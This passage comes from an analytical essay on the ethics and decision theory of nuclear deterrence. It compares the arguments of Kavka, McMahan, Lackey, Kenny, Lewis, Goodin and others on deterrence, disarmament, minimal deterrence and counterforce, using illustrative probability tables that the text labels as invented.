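McMahan, who argues for disarmament mainly for the sake of future generations, accepts for the sake of argument that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament. He points out that this does not show that deterrence passes the test, because the test contains four probabilities and Kavka's premise compares only two. The premise leaves out the chance of being dominated despite having a deterrent and the chance of nuclear war despite having disarmed.

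The figures in this table are invented. In both cases the chance of war under deterrence is 5 per cent and the chance of domination after disarmament is 8 per cent, so Kavka's premise holds.

| | Nuclear war | Domination | Either disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A: deterrence | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| Case A: disarmament | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
| Case B: deterrence | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Case B: disarmament | 1% | 8% | 9% |

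Disarmament passes the test in Case A and deterrence passes it in Case B. The cases differ only in the two probabilities that are not part of the premise.

McMahan also says that, to fill the gap, Kavka needs to assume that nuclear war after disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. The larger risk under disarmament would then exceed the larger risk under deterrence, and the smaller risk under disarmament would at least equal the smaller risk under deterrence. The total risk would therefore be lower under deterrence, whatever the exact numbers were. Case B only just meets this assumption, because its two smaller risks are equal.

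Without that assumption, rankings aren't enough to decide the matter. In Case A the most likely of the four events is domination after disarmament, followed by war under deterrence, domination under deterrence and war after disarmament. If the first figure rises from 8 to 12 per cent, the order stays the same, but disarmament's total becomes 12.5 per cent against 9 for deterrence, so deterrence passes. A government that knew only the order could not tell these two situations apart, which is awkward for Kavka because he designed his principle for people who know only the order.

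#### Whether the missing assumption is true

McMahan thinks it "not implausible" that the missing assumption is false, though he does not claim to have disproved it. He expects the chance of nuclear war after disarmament to be very low. A country without nuclear weapons poses no offensive nuclear threat, so the Soviets would have no defensive reason to attack it. They might want to stop it from rearming, but that would mean destroying its many nuclear reactors, and the fallout would spread around the world. He also argues that anyone who believes the warnings of the most committed supporters of nuclear weapons can't treat the risk of domination under deterrence as negligible. These supporters had argued for years that apparently small weaknesses in the American position could give the Soviets a psychological advantage and let them coerce the United States into surrender. McMahan cites "Deterring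 Our Deterrent" (1976–77), by the American strategist Paul Nitze.

That last point is effective against Nitze's allies, but less so against someone who thought the warnings exaggerated. McMahan concedes that the probability of domination under deterrence is low. The missing assumption then depends on which of two small probabilities is smaller, and there was little evidence on that.

The answer also depends partly on definitions. McMahan reserves the term "nuclear war" for extensive use of nuclear weapons with widespread destruction. If the Soviets fired one or two missiles at a disarmed America to force it to surrender, he would count the result as domination. Kavka's totals would be the same either way, since they include the event once. But McMahan's definition lowers the probability of "war" after disarmament, which makes the missing assumption seem less plausible. Counting those strikes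 as war instead would make the assumption Kavka needs more plausible, but it would also lower the probability of domination, which could undermine his original premise.

McMahan doubts the original premise too. He thinks war under deterrence is more likely than Kavka allowed, partly because false alarms are frequent and partly because each side's counterforce weapons threaten the other's ability to retaliate. He also thinks domination after disarmament is less likely than many people assumed. Attempted blackmail would almost certainly push the United States to rearm and might frighten other countries into building their own weapons. Even if the blackmail succeeded, the Soviets would have to control a large, hostile population on another continent.

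A defender of deterrence can answer most of this by claiming more than a ranking. Suppose he thinks that domination after disarmament is at least 50 per cent likely and that war under deterrence is at most 2 per cent likely. Disarmament then fails the test unless the chance of domination under deterrence is 48 per cent or more, which hardly anyone believed. The omitted probabilities matter only when the two in Kavka's premise are fairly close, as 5 and 8 per cent are. So McMahan's objection works against someone who offers only a ranking, but not against someone who thinks the gap is enormous. However, a person who can put even rough limits on the probabilities is no longer in two-dimensional uncertainty, and others can fairly ask him for rough limits on the utilities as well.

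### How much worse war would have to be

Kavka's test uses the fact that war is worse than domination nowhere at all. A war adds exactly as much to a policy's total as a spell of domination does. To see what this leaves out, let domination have a badness of 1 and let war be r times as bad. The expected badness of each policy is then

deterrence: r × P(war under deterrence) + P(domination under deterrence)

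disarmament: r × P(war under disarmament) + P(domination under disarmament).

Subtract one from the other, and assume that disarming lowers the probability of war. Disarmament has the better expected value whenever

r > (rise in P(domination)) / (fall in P(war)),

where both changes are those that disarming would bring about. In Case B disarming raises the probability of domination by 7 points, from 1 to 8 per cent, and lowers the probability of war by 4 points, from 5 to 1. The break-even point is 7/4, or 1.75. If war is more than 1.75 times as bad as domination, disarmament is better on expected value, although it is half as likely again to end in disaster.

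The next table gives the scores for Case B on a scale where the certainty of domination would score 100. Lower scores are better.

| How many times as bad as domination war is | Deterrence | Disarmament | Better policy on expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | Deterrence |
| 1.75 | 9.75 | 9.75 | Equal |
| 3 | 16 | 11 | Disarmament |
| 5 | 26 | 13 | Disarmament |

When r is 1, the scores are the total probabilities of disaster. Following the disaster avoidance principle therefore always leads to the same choice as comparing expected values with the two disasters treated as equally bad. But Kavka's government is confident that war is worse, which means that r is greater than 1. By following the principle, it acts as if r were 1, the value most favourable to deterrence.

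A result in favour of disarmament is therefore stronger evidence than a result in favour of deterrence. If disarmament passes Kavka's test, the rise in the probability of domination is no greater than the fall in the probability of war, so disarmament must also have the higher expected value for any r above 1. In Case A, for example, the break-even point is 4/4.5, or about 0.9, and a government could disarm without asking how much worse war would be. If deterrence passes, the break-even point is above 1, and the policy with the higher expected value depends on r, which measures how much worse war would be than domination.

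#### Are the two disasters near enough?

The best defence of the principle is that war and domination are so close in badness that the ratio between them does not matter. Kavka did class both as disasters for mankind. The patient's choice seems sensible for the same reason, because death and paralysis are both catastrophes for her. If the illness threatened only the hearing in one ear, the rankings would not change, since death would still be worse and less likely. But few people would accept a serious risk of death to save the hearing in one ear, and the principle's advice would then depend mostly on whether that loss counts as a "disaster".

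Deterrence has the higher expected value only if war is not too much worse than domination, and the limit depends on the probabilities. In Case B, war must be less than 1.75 times as bad as domination. Suppose instead that deterrence brings a 2 per cent chance of war and a 1 per cent chance of domination, and that disarmament brings a 0.5 per cent chance of war and a 40 per cent chance of domination. Disarming now raises the chance of domination by 39 percentage points and lowers the chance of war by 1.5, so deterrence is the better choice as long as war is less than 26 times as bad as domination. Someone without reliable probabilities can't tell which kind of case they face, and so can't say whether war is too much worse than domination for deterrence to be the better choice.

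McMahan gives reasons to think that nuclear war would be far worse than Soviet domination, even without counting future generations. The usual complaint against Soviet rule was that it denied people political, social and economic freedom. He argues that those freedoms would not survive a nuclear war either, because any government that emerged afterward would be authoritarian. If so, war would bring much of what makes domination bad and would also kill most of the population. He adds that for many people in neutral countries, life in a Soviet-dominated world might be no worse than it already was, while a war could kill them. However, domination might itself begin with a few coercive nuclear strikes. McMahan accepts that this would make it worse, which would reduce the gap.

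Kavka could reply that nobody can put a reliable number on such comparisons, which is why he wanted a principle that doesn't need one. This reply has some force, because it is easier to see that nuclear war is vastly worse than peace than to say how many times worse it is than domination. But his moral assumption already relies on rough judgements of size, since he lets utilitarian considerations override other duties when outcomes differ enormously in value. And in Case B the government only has to judge whether war is at least twice as bad as domination. A person could be confident of that without knowing whether the true figure is five or fifty.

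#### A rival principle

McMahan prefers the rule behind his own case for disarmament, that a policy should lower the chance of the worse outcome without raising the chance of the lesser one by significantly more. Any other bad effects must not outweigh the gain. Kavka's test, McMahan's rule and expected value then differ only in how much they let the chance of domination rise for each point taken off the chance of war. Under Kavka's principle, disarmament passes only if the rise is smaller than the fall. Under expected value, the rise can be up to r times as large as the fall. McMahan permits a rise somewhat larger than the fall and says the acceptable rise grows with the importance of preventing war, but he gives no figure. It is unclear whether he would accept the 7-point rise in Case B for a 4-point fall. His rule avoids Kavka's mistake of scoring the disasters equally, but it doesn't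 define "significantly", so it leaves open how large a rise is acceptable, which he and Kavka would need to agree on.

He also describes a case, which he credits to the philosopher Robert McKim, in which Kavka's principle might be the better guide. If domination after disarmament is almost certain, as many people believed, it might be rational to prefer deterrence because it would at least leave some hope of avoiding both war and domination. This might be so even if disarming would not raise the chance of domination by much more than it lowered the chance of war.

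In this case, disarmament makes domination nearly certain. McMahan grants that domination is unlikely under deterrence, so disarmament must greatly raise the chance of domination and lower the chance of war by nearly as much. War must therefore be very likely under deterrence. For example, deterrence might carry an 85 per cent chance of war and a 5 per cent chance of domination, while disarmament carries no chance of war and a 98 per cent chance of domination. Deterrence then leaves a 10 per cent chance of escaping both disasters, and disarmament leaves only 2 per cent. Kavka's principle favours deterrence here, but he conceded that limiting the disaster matters more than avoiding it when war is this likely.

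## Minimal deterrence and counterforce between the two extremes

Kavka and Lackey each compared having a deterrent with having none. In Kenny's example of such a comparison, a defender of the deterrent might suppose that nuclear war is ten times as bad as communist domination, that disarmament makes domination virtually certain, and that the deterrent carries at most a 1 per cent chance of war. On these figures, keeping the deterrent is ten times as rational as giving it up. But the figures don't determine how large the deterrent should be, such as whether to keep ten thousand warheads or two hundred.

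The next table has four rows instead of two, and its figures are invented. A two-sided war fought with 1980s arsenals counts as 100 units of harm, and domination as 20.

| Policy | Chance of nuclear war | Harm if it happens | Chance of domination | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence as practised in the 1980s | 4% | 100 | 2% | 4.4 |
| Counterforce | 5% | 60 | 1% | 3.2 |
| Minimal deterrence | 2% | 70 | 3% | 2.0 |
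| Unilateral nuclear disarmament | 1% | 10 | 20% | 4.1 |

Disarmament comes out slightly better than 1980s deterrence, but both are about twice as bad as minimal deterrence. Minimal deterrence is also the best choice under Kavka's disaster avoidance principle, because its two chances of disaster add up to 5 per cent, compared with 6 per cent each for counterforce and 1980s deterrence and 21 per cent for disarmament. Disarmament is still the best choice under maximin.

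Comparing four policies requires twelve estimates, up from six for two policies, and a single bad estimate can change which policy ranks first. If minimal deterrence left a 10 per cent chance of domination rather than 3 per cent, it would score 3.4 and counterforce would rank first.

### What a smaller arsenal gains and loses

Supporters of minimal deterrence expect a small arsenal to prevent an attack about as well as a large one, because an enemy who would lose his main cities has little reason to care how many more warheads would follow. They also think the extra weapons do harm.

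One reason, Kenny points out, is that each weapon installed in a country is another target for the enemy's warheads. Churchill said in 1951 that the American atomic base in East Anglia had made Britain "the target and perhaps the bull's eye". Kenny adds that wanting to remove an enemy's weapons can be a motive for war, and gives the example of the Pershing II missiles in Europe, which were eight minutes' flight from the outskirts of Moscow. A small force hidden at sea gives the enemy fewer targets, and if that force can't destroy the enemy's missiles, the enemy has no need to fire them early.

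Lewis adds that both sides can have enough weapons at the same time. Each needs only enough surviving weapons to destroy the other's cities, so neither gains by building more. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting* (2023), which opposes minimal deterrence, lists the absence of an arms race among the advantages people claim for threatening cities, along with low cost and compatibility with arms control.

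A smaller arsenal also leaves fewer weapons that could go off by accident or that a crew could fire without orders. If each weapon had a one-in-a-million chance per year of an unauthorised launch, the yearly chance of such a launch would be about 1 per cent with ten thousand weapons and about 0.05 per cent with five hundred. But this assumes that the remaining weapons are as safe as the average. Lackey thought that submarines had the worst command-and-control problems and perhaps posed the greatest danger of accidental or unauthorised attack. If the remaining five hundred weapons were on submarines and each was twenty times as likely as the average to be launched without orders, the cut would not reduce this risk.

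The damage from a nuclear war doesn't fall in proportion to the number of warheads. Each American missile submarine carried about 200 warheads, according to Lackey, and a few submarines could deliver the 100 megatons that some scientists thought sufficient for a nuclear winter. Minimal deterrence would substantially reduce the climatic harm only if the arsenal stayed below that level.

"Minimal" can also describe either the size of an arsenal or its purpose. *Out on a Nuclear Limb* (Lackey, 1987) gives these separate names. "Minimal" deterrence keeps the capacity to strike back but without redundant delivery systems, so a country might have submarines and no bombers or land-based missiles. "Finite" deterrence uses nuclear weapons only to deter a first strike. A government could keep all three systems for that purpose alone, so finite deterrence need not be minimal. Minimal deterrence need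 not be finite either, since a government with only submarines could threaten to use them if Soviet tanks entered West Germany. McMahan's definition of minimal deterrence, which would deter only a nuclear attack, combines the two.

A country that relies on submarines as its only delivery system loses its whole deterrent if the enemy learns how to find them. Threatening retaliation only for nuclear attack makes a country less likely to turn a conventional war into a nuclear one, but it may make conventional war more likely.

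### Kenny's proposals

Kenny wanted the West to make large cuts without waiting for the Soviet Union. According to Lackey, Kenny's proposals would remove short- and intermediate-range missiles from Western Europe, cut the British and French forces substantially, cancel all new Western nuclear systems and scrap America's strategic bombers and land-based missiles. NATO would strengthen its conventional forces. A few missile submarines would remain as a hedge against nuclear blackmail.

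Kenny combined the submarines with a policy of "possession without use". Western governments would announce that they would never use nuclear weapons on cities or on military targets near them, and crews would have standing orders to refuse any command to do so. He thought this could still deter, because an enemy fears a nation's power to use its weapons, whatever its leaders say they intend. It would also remove his main objection to the existing policy, the willingness to commit mass murder.

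Lackey doubted that the crews would obey their orders not to fire. Officers whose only job was to tend nuclear weapons would have to refuse to fire them even if the President told them to, possibly after an attack on their own country, and he expected their training to fail under that pressure. For a consequentialist, Kenny's submarines are therefore a small deterrent with some unknown chance of use, and their crews' good intentions matter only to the extent that they reduce that chance.

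Lackey also asked why the danger of blackmail should justify submarines but not bombers. He thought the right answer was that three delivery systems carry a greater risk than one, counting both the probability and the severity of disaster. A supporter of minimal deterrence can give that answer, but Kenny could not, because he condemned deterrence for what it made people willing to do.

Cancelling a weapon does not always improve safety. Cancelling all new systems would have stopped the Midgetman, a planned single-warhead missile meant to replace missiles that carried several warheads each. Multi-warhead missiles give both sides a reason to fire first, because one incoming warhead can destroy many at once. Lackey thought that building the Midgetman might be the best step towards peace that was politically possible at the time.

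### The case for counterforce

Payne (2023) favours counterforce but grants that it requires more of American forces than threatening cities does, because the targets are more numerous and harder to threaten. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that preparing no option more flexible than mutual assured destruction would be an abdication of duty.

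Supporters of counterforce think it makes war less likely because an enemy will find threats against military targets easier to believe than threats against his cities. If war comes anyway, they expect fewer deaths, because fewer people live near missile fields than in cities. Kenny called one version of this argument the most powerful ethical defence of the deterrent. In that version, the West would attack command structures, transport, industry and armies in the field while leaving most of the enemy's population alive.

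Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, argues for aiming at an adversary's military power and senior leaders, using conventional weapons wherever they would be enough and otherwise the lowest-yield nuclear weapon possible. He thinks dictators may care little about their civilians but do care about their armies, their hold on power and their own lives. Better technology supports his case. An early Polaris missile carried a large warhead and would have missed its target by over a mile half the time, while some current American weapons are far more accurate and can be set to a lower yield.

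### Why weapons that can hit missiles invite a first strike

The main objection to counterforce is that a force able to destroy missiles works best before the enemy has fired them. Lewis argues that an excellent counterforce arsenal would not stay excellent after being attacked, so its owner has a reason to strike first. The enemy can see this, and so has a reason to use its own missiles before losing them.

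Suppose that in a crisis a leader expects to lose 100 units if the enemy strikes first, 60 if he strikes first and destroys some of the enemy's missiles, and nothing if both hold back. If he waits, his expected loss is 100 multiplied by the chance that the enemy is about to attack, so he does better to strike first once he puts that chance above 60 per cent. If his weapons couldn't hit missiles, striking first would save him almost nothing, and he would have to be nearly certain of an attack before it made sense to strike. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side also has to consider how much the other fears an attack.

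Only some ways of limiting damage have this effect. Sparing cities and using smaller warheads saves lives in the enemy's country and gives neither side a reason to strike early. Destroying missiles saves lives at home only if the attack comes before the other side launches them, which gives both sides a reason to strike early. A counterforce policy is therefore more dangerous the more it relies on destroying missiles to limit damage.

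Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, a technical study republished in 2026, supports the objection with historical evidence. He cites declassified records as strong evidence that American commanders fully intended to strike Soviet forces pre-emptively, though he leaves open whether civilian leaders would have given the order. Soviet targeting doctrine also called for pre-emption until at least 1968–69, and apparently until 1975.

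Sagan concedes that counterforce can raise fears of pre-emption and that targeting leaders can make them fear a sudden strike on themselves. But he "would rather accept those risks" than rely on threats against cities, which an adversary might think are bluffs. The disagreement is therefore partly about which danger makes war more likely.

### How much extra risk a milder war is worth

If counterforce reduces the damage a war does by a fraction c, each war does 1 − c times as much damage as before. Expected war damage then falls only if the chance of war rises by less than a factor of 1/(1 − c). For a cut of 40 per cent, the factor is 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

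| Cut in the damage of a war | Counterforce loses if it multiplies the chance of war by more than | Limit if the chance was 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 | 3.75% |
| 40% | 1.67 | 5% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 7.5% |
| 80% | 5 | 15% |

Like Lackey's factor of fifteen, this test doesn't require knowing the original probability of war. If supporters are right that credible threats make war less likely, counterforce passes easily because it reduces both the likelihood of war and the damage war would do. The limit matters only if critics are right that counterforce makes war more likely.

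The result also depends on which policy counterforce replaces. In the invented table above, counterforce raises the chance of war from 4 per cent under 1980s deterrence to 5 per cent, a factor of 1.25, which is well below the limit of 1.67. Compared with minimal deterrence, counterforce makes war 2.5 times as likely but only a seventh less harmful, which would justify making war at most 1.17 times as likely. Counting counterforce's lower chance of domination raises this limit to 1.5, but counterforce is still the worse policy. Showing that counterforce improves on a large mixed arsenal is therefore not enough to show that anyone should adopt it.

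### Lewis's small arsenal with military targets

In *Finite counterforce* (1989), the longer original of his article on MAD and NUTS, Lewis says that the contest between the two makes a strong case for renouncing nuclear deterrence, although renouncing it has grave risks of its own. He rejects the choice between them by separating what a country buys from what it plans to do in a war. He argues that it should buy a small arsenal, as supporters of minimal deterrence advise. If deterrence fails, it should fire what remains at the enemy's forces, while taking care to spare civilians.

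This depends on what he calls existential deterrence, the hypothesis that an arsenal deters merely by existing. He compares the arsenal to a tiger in a house. A sensible burglar doesn't work out what the tiger would do at each step, because he knows that nobody can be sure what a tiger will do. Likewise, a cautious enemy who faces weapons capable of destroying his cities will worry that they might be used that way, whatever the official plan says. The country therefore needs neither a threat to massacre civilians nor an arsenal large enough to make counterforce highly credible.

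The weapons would suit military targets, but there would be only enough of them to match the modest counterforce capacity that a minimal deterrent already has. Lewis reasoned that they would therefore create no more temptation to strike first than a minimal deterrent does. He also wanted command systems that would survive an attack, because these help a country retaliate but add nothing to its ability to strike first. Such a force could not save the country from terrible damage, but Lewis argued that even if tens of millions are already dead, it is still worth saving tens of millions more.

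If Lewis is right about existential deterrence, his policy has the same chance of war as minimal deterrence and less harm if war occurs, so it is better whatever that chance is. If he is wrong, the enemy may fear his policy less, which could make war more likely. If, for example, his policy reduces the harm of a war from 70 to 50, it is still better as long as war is less than 1.4 times as likely as under minimal deterrence.

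Lewis's *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) explains why he thought deterrence was easy. Philosophers had puzzled over whether it can be right to intend a retaliation that would serve no purpose. Lewis thought that no real commander could know that he faced such a choice. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of his country would survive, how many missiles the enemy had left or whether a counterattack might stop the war. A counterattack might be right, and intending to launch one only if it was right would provide, in Lewis's words, "deterrence galore". Even an attack confined to the enemy's unfired missiles would destroy much else, and the enemy could not be sure that the retaliation would stop there.

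He also thinks the American arsenal of the late 1940s deterred Stalin, though it was tiny by later standards. He says there is a great deal of experience with deterrence and almost none with nuclear war, yet advocates of nuclear war-fighting are sceptical about deterrence and optimistic about winning a nuclear war.

That experience is weaker evidence than Lewis suggests, since nobody knows what Stalin would have done if America had had no bomb. Kavka and Kenny suspected that limited threats work only because they are backed by a threat to answer an all-out attack in kind. Lewis replied that even in the worst case, the threat of a counterattack meant to serve a good purpose would deter well enough.

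His limit on numbers would also be hard to maintain. Leitenberg explains that a missile that can destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch of blast pressure probably can't destroy one built for 2,000. An arsenal's counterforce capacity can therefore rise or fall with what the enemy builds, even if the arsenal itself doesn't change. The enemy would also have to believe that there were no hidden missiles.

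### What evidence could settle the two numbers

The damage figure is easier to study, because it depends partly on accuracy, yields, wind and where people live. Kenny used a British government exercise, Operation Square Leg, which assumed that no bombs fell on inner London and that five targets around its edge were hit. A later study estimated that 5 million people in the London area would die within two months. Kenny inferred that a "limited" attack on military and economic targets in the Warsaw Pact countries would probably kill tens of millions. The exercise was based on the weapons of its day, so it is weak evidence of what Sagan's smaller warheads would do.

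Estimates of how many missiles a strike would destroy vary widely. Leitenberg surveyed more than 40 models of American and Soviet counterforce exchanges and concluded that most reported estimates of American losses were much too high, because they oversimplified and ignored major uncertainties. Nobody had fired hundreds of missiles at once, so nobody knew how reliable or accurate they would be. The country under attack might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrived, so the warheads would hit empty silos. The same doubts apply to an American strike, and so to any claim that it would reduce damage by 40 per cent.

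The figure also depends on the opponent. The Federation of American Scientists judged that limiting damage was essentially hopeless when Russia had thousands of weapons, but might be less hopeless against much smaller arsenals. Sagan similarly distinguishes North Korea, whose force is small and vulnerable, from Russia and China, which could retaliate after any first strike. A 40 per cent cut might therefore be too low an estimate for some opponents and far too high for others.

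Even a good model of the opening strikes would leave out what happens next. Kenny pointed out that American strategy called for early attacks on Soviet command systems, which might leave nobody able to order a ceasefire. He also noted that defenders of limited strikes expected the Soviets to show restraint in return. But the Soviets would spare Western cities mainly because they feared for their own, and these defenders said their policy did not involve threatening Soviet cities.

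The main evidence on the chance of war is the history of crises. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) examine four crises that advocates of nuclear superiority cite: the Cuban missile crisis, the 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. These advocates, including the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, argue that the side with the better arsenal can make its opponent back down. Preble and Ruiz find that the leaders involved treated superiority as irrelevant at best and as a source of dangerous pressure at worst. They conclude that a country needs a force that can survive an attack and retaliate, and that anything more looks offensive and provokes countermeasures.

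The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard such cases are to interpret. Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger as recalling that the Soviet Union had 60 or 70 truly strategic weapons in 1962, while the United States had about 2,000. The Soviets withdrew their missiles, which fits Kroenig's view. But the American advantage did not prevent what Kenny calls the closest approach to nuclear war, and Preble and Ruiz stress that the United States, despite its supposed superiority, also made concessions.

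Their report is stronger evidence against seeking superiority than against every kind of counterforce. Lewis's arsenal would meet their standard of sufficiency, and Sagan's targets do not require the largest force. They also consider only how to deter attacks on a country's own territory. Much of the American case for counterforce was about protecting allies. A threat to destroy Soviet cities was least believable for that purpose, because carrying it out would invite the destruction of American cities.

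The debate is active again because China is enlarging its arsenal. A congressional commission concluded in 2023 that the United States, facing two nuclear rivals, needed a larger force, a different mix of weapons, or both. David Trachtenberg, a former defence official, told a symposium that it was a fallacy to abandon counterforce and return to targeting cities (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). Preble and Ruiz think current American plans for new weapons and missile defences amount to a bid for dominance and risk an arms race.

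Neither side has measured how much counterforce changes the chance of war. Sagan leaves open whether accurate, low-yield weapons strengthen deterrence, make nuclear use more likely or do both. Four crises with different leaders and different near misses are not enough evidence to tell whether counterforce multiplies the chance of war by 1.2 or by 2. If counterforce cuts the damage from a war by 40 per cent, its expected damage is lower than that of the policy it replaces at a factor of 1.2, but higher at a factor of 2.

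## The case against calculating with unknown probabilities

Lackey, Kavka and McMahan disagreed about how likely the disasters were, but all three thought a government could learn something by comparing their chances. Some of their contemporaries thought nobody could make the comparison, though their reasons differed. Better evidence about war might satisfy a critic who distrusts the probabilities, but not one who thinks deaths and lost freedoms can't be added together.

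### Goodin's objection to the odds

In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty* (1995), the book version of a 1985 article, the political philosopher Robert Goodin considers three possible sources for a probability of nuclear war. The first is past frequencies, but he thought thirty-five years of peace was too short a run when even a very small chance of war is unacceptable. Governments can't collect more data by trial and error either, because the first error might kill the people who would have learned from it. The second is a theory of how conflicts start and escalate, but none of the many such theories had proved better than its rivals. The third is personal judgement. People will give a best guess if pressed, and can even make their guesses consistent with one another, but Goodin cites psychological research showing that people are poor at estimating probabilities and too confident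 in their estimates.

Goodin thinks the ignorance goes deeper than not knowing whether the chance of war is 10 or 15 per cent. Theorists disagreed even about whether cruise missiles, space-based defences or the spread of nuclear weapons made all-out war more or less likely. If he is right, a government can't trust rankings of probabilities either, so the objection applies as much to Kavka's disaster avoidance principle as to Lackey's casualty comparison. At most, anyone can claim that deterrence will probably prevent war. Goodin therefore calls it "playing the odds without knowing the odds", and thinks it worse than betting the family home on unpredictable dice.

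Goodin argues that a government that prepares for everything because it distrusts its forecasts will not be fully protected against any one danger. He adds that some preparations, such as plans for rebuilding after a war, could provoke an opponent.

#### Asking what is possible

Goodin's alternative, which he calls "possibilistic" reasoning, classes every outcome as impossible, possible or certain. A policy does good if it makes a terrible outcome impossible or makes a certain disaster merely possible. Making a disaster less likely doesn't count, because nobody can tell whether a policy has done so.

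He doesn't recommend this for ordinary decisions. He gives two conditions, either of which would justify it, and thinks nuclear policy meets both. One is that the possible loss is virtually infinite, since an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. The other is that, in a case where the choice might make a moral difference, we can reliably judge what is possible but not what is probable.

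Lackey objected that by this logic people should clear their homes of everything they could use to commit murder. Goodin replied that people had long experience with kitchen knives and could reasonably estimate how often they were used for murder, but had no comparable experience with nuclear weapons.

Goodin then argues that the United States could make all-out nuclear war impossible by giving up its nuclear weapons and reorganising its conventional forces purely for defence. He sees no credible scenario in which the Soviet Union would launch a full-scale nuclear attack on such a country, because a conqueror doesn't set out to destroy what he is trying to win. The claim covers only all-out war, since the Soviets might still explode a few weapons to back up blackmail or stop the Americans from rearming. Goodin also assumes that no third country has a vast arsenal, and that the remaining superpower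 is minimally rational and wants what states usually want, such as wealth and power. He allows that a country facing a mad or genocidal government may keep its weapons.

#### Whether probability comes back

The case depends on the word "impossible", which people questioned when Goodin presented it at a conference in Aspen. Marc Trachtenberg pointed out that if war had broken out around 1950, the United States would almost certainly have dropped every atomic bomb it had on the Soviet Union, which could hardly have replied in kind. Goodin answered that the Americans planned to do this only if the Soviets launched an overwhelming conventional assault on Western Europe, whereas his disarmed superpower would threaten nobody. This is a good reply as long as the disarmed country keeps its forces defensive and stays out of wars that matter greatly to its rival, but whether it would do so for decades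 is a matter of likelihood.

Rearmament raises a similar problem. Goodin admitted that a mad or genocidal leader might one day control the remaining arsenal, but he was "inclined to assume" that others would see such a leader coming and could rearm in time. The strategist Colin Gray doubted that anyone is good at predicting them and thought that rebuilding a country's defences might take a decade or more. Goodin replied that no leader can start a holocaust on his first day in office and that quicker defences might be enough. Both were arguing about how often people recognise dangerous leaders early and how long rearming takes. Goodin's case requires that there be enough warning to rearm, because otherwise disarmament leaves the country open to the attack he called impossible.

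If a country can rearm in time, a two-sided war is also possible again. Kenny observes that even a disarmed nation that knows how to make nuclear weapons runs some risk that its leaders will use them murderously in a crisis. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books feared that mad leaders might take power in a disarmed West and rebuild the arsenal. All-out war is then possible under both policies, so Goodin's categories show no difference between them. Arguing that war is further away after disarmament because more has to happen first requires comparing probabilities.

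Goodin also says that a government should close off as many paths to a bad outcome as it can. Counting paths doesn't solve the problem, because the count depends on how someone divides them. A false alarm is one path, or two if someone counts an operator's mistake and a failed computer chip separately. The Laplace criterion, which gives every possibility the same probability, has the same weakness.

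Calling the loss infinite does not help either. If all-out war is infinitely bad and both policies leave some chance of it, both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation cannot rank them. If the loss is enormous but finite, the comparison again depends on the probability of war under each policy, which is unknown.

Goodin recognises that governments have other goals, such as avoiding tyranny. His argument requires only that avoiding all-out war be as important as all of these goals together. A government that disarms achieves the main goal and can still pursue the others to some extent, for example by conventional defence. A government that keeps its weapons can at best achieve the others. Suppose avoiding war is worth 100 points and the other goals together are also worth 100. If conventional defence secures 30 points' worth of the other goals, disarmament scores 130 and deterrence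 at most 100.

But a country whose deterrent never fails avoids war and also achieves its other goals, which is worth 200. If deterrence has a 90 per cent chance of success and the country loses everything otherwise, the expected value is 180. Deterrence is better than disarmament as long as its chance of success is above 65 per cent. Goodin would say that nobody knows whether the chance is 90 per cent or 50. He may be right, but he gives no credit in his own sum for the possibility that deterrence avoids war, and it is hard to justify this by saying that the probability is unknown. His criticism of the estimates is much more convincing than his alternative method.

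### Outcomes with no common measure

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez would object to the calculation even if the probability of war were known because, they argue, the outcomes have no common measure. According to a New Blackfriars review of their book *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), they hold that no consequentialist argument can produce the morally right decision by weighing future consequences.

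To compare the expected values of policies that risk nuclear war and domination, a government has to say how many times worse war would be than domination. Kavka thought nobody could give a reliable figure. If the two outcomes have no common measure, no such figure exists.

Failing to rank two outcomes is different from finding them equal. Suppose someone can't say whether ten years of foreign rule would be worse than a war that killed 100,000 people. If the two were exactly equal, shortening the occupation by a week would make it the better outcome. But most people who couldn't choose before would still be unable to choose. This would happen if lives and political freedom had no common measure, but also if they had one that people knew only roughly.

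The objection is most damaging where a policy exchanges one kind of harm for another, as disarmament does if it lowers the risk of war and raises the risk of domination. A comparison of deaths with deaths, like Lackey's, at least uses a single unit, though a critic can still deny that adding up lives is the right way to value them. Someone can also doubt that there is an exact exchange rate between lives and freedom and still be confident that the death of half a continent would be worse than a decade of foreign rule. Anyone who thinks the two have no common measure must explain where that confidence comes from. The objection also counts against consequentialists on both sides, because if harms can't be totaled, neither disarmament nor deterrence can have the better total.

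### Kenny's wager and Lackey's answer

Lackey describes Kenny as holding that nobody knows the probabilities, but Kenny goes further and argues that a government should avoid the policy that might lead to nuclear devastation, whatever the relative probabilities, because devastation is so much worse than Russian domination. He takes this argument from the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who said that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite and the loss from wrongly believing is small. Kenny grants that devastation is not literally an infinite evil, but thinks it enough that the two evils are on quite different scales.

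Kenny's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the odds being unknown. His rule is maximin, limited to cases where one option's worst outcome is vastly worse than the other's. This limit lets him avoid some of maximin's odd results, such as accepting near-certain paralysis rather than a small risk of death, provided death and paralysis are similar enough in badness. But he would still have to prefer certain domination to a one-in-a-million chance of nuclear war.

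Kenny also thinks it is a mistake to speak of the risk of war as if war were a storm or a flood. A nuclear war between the superpowers needs two sides, so a government that estimates its probability is partly predicting its own decisions. Kenny imagines someone who wants to end an affair but keeps going where he is likely to meet his lover. His friends would think him imprudent and also doubt his sincerity. However, the government that builds an arsenal may not be the one that decides whether to fire it. Kenny accepts this and says that each administration must consider what its successors are likely to do, which requires a forecast.

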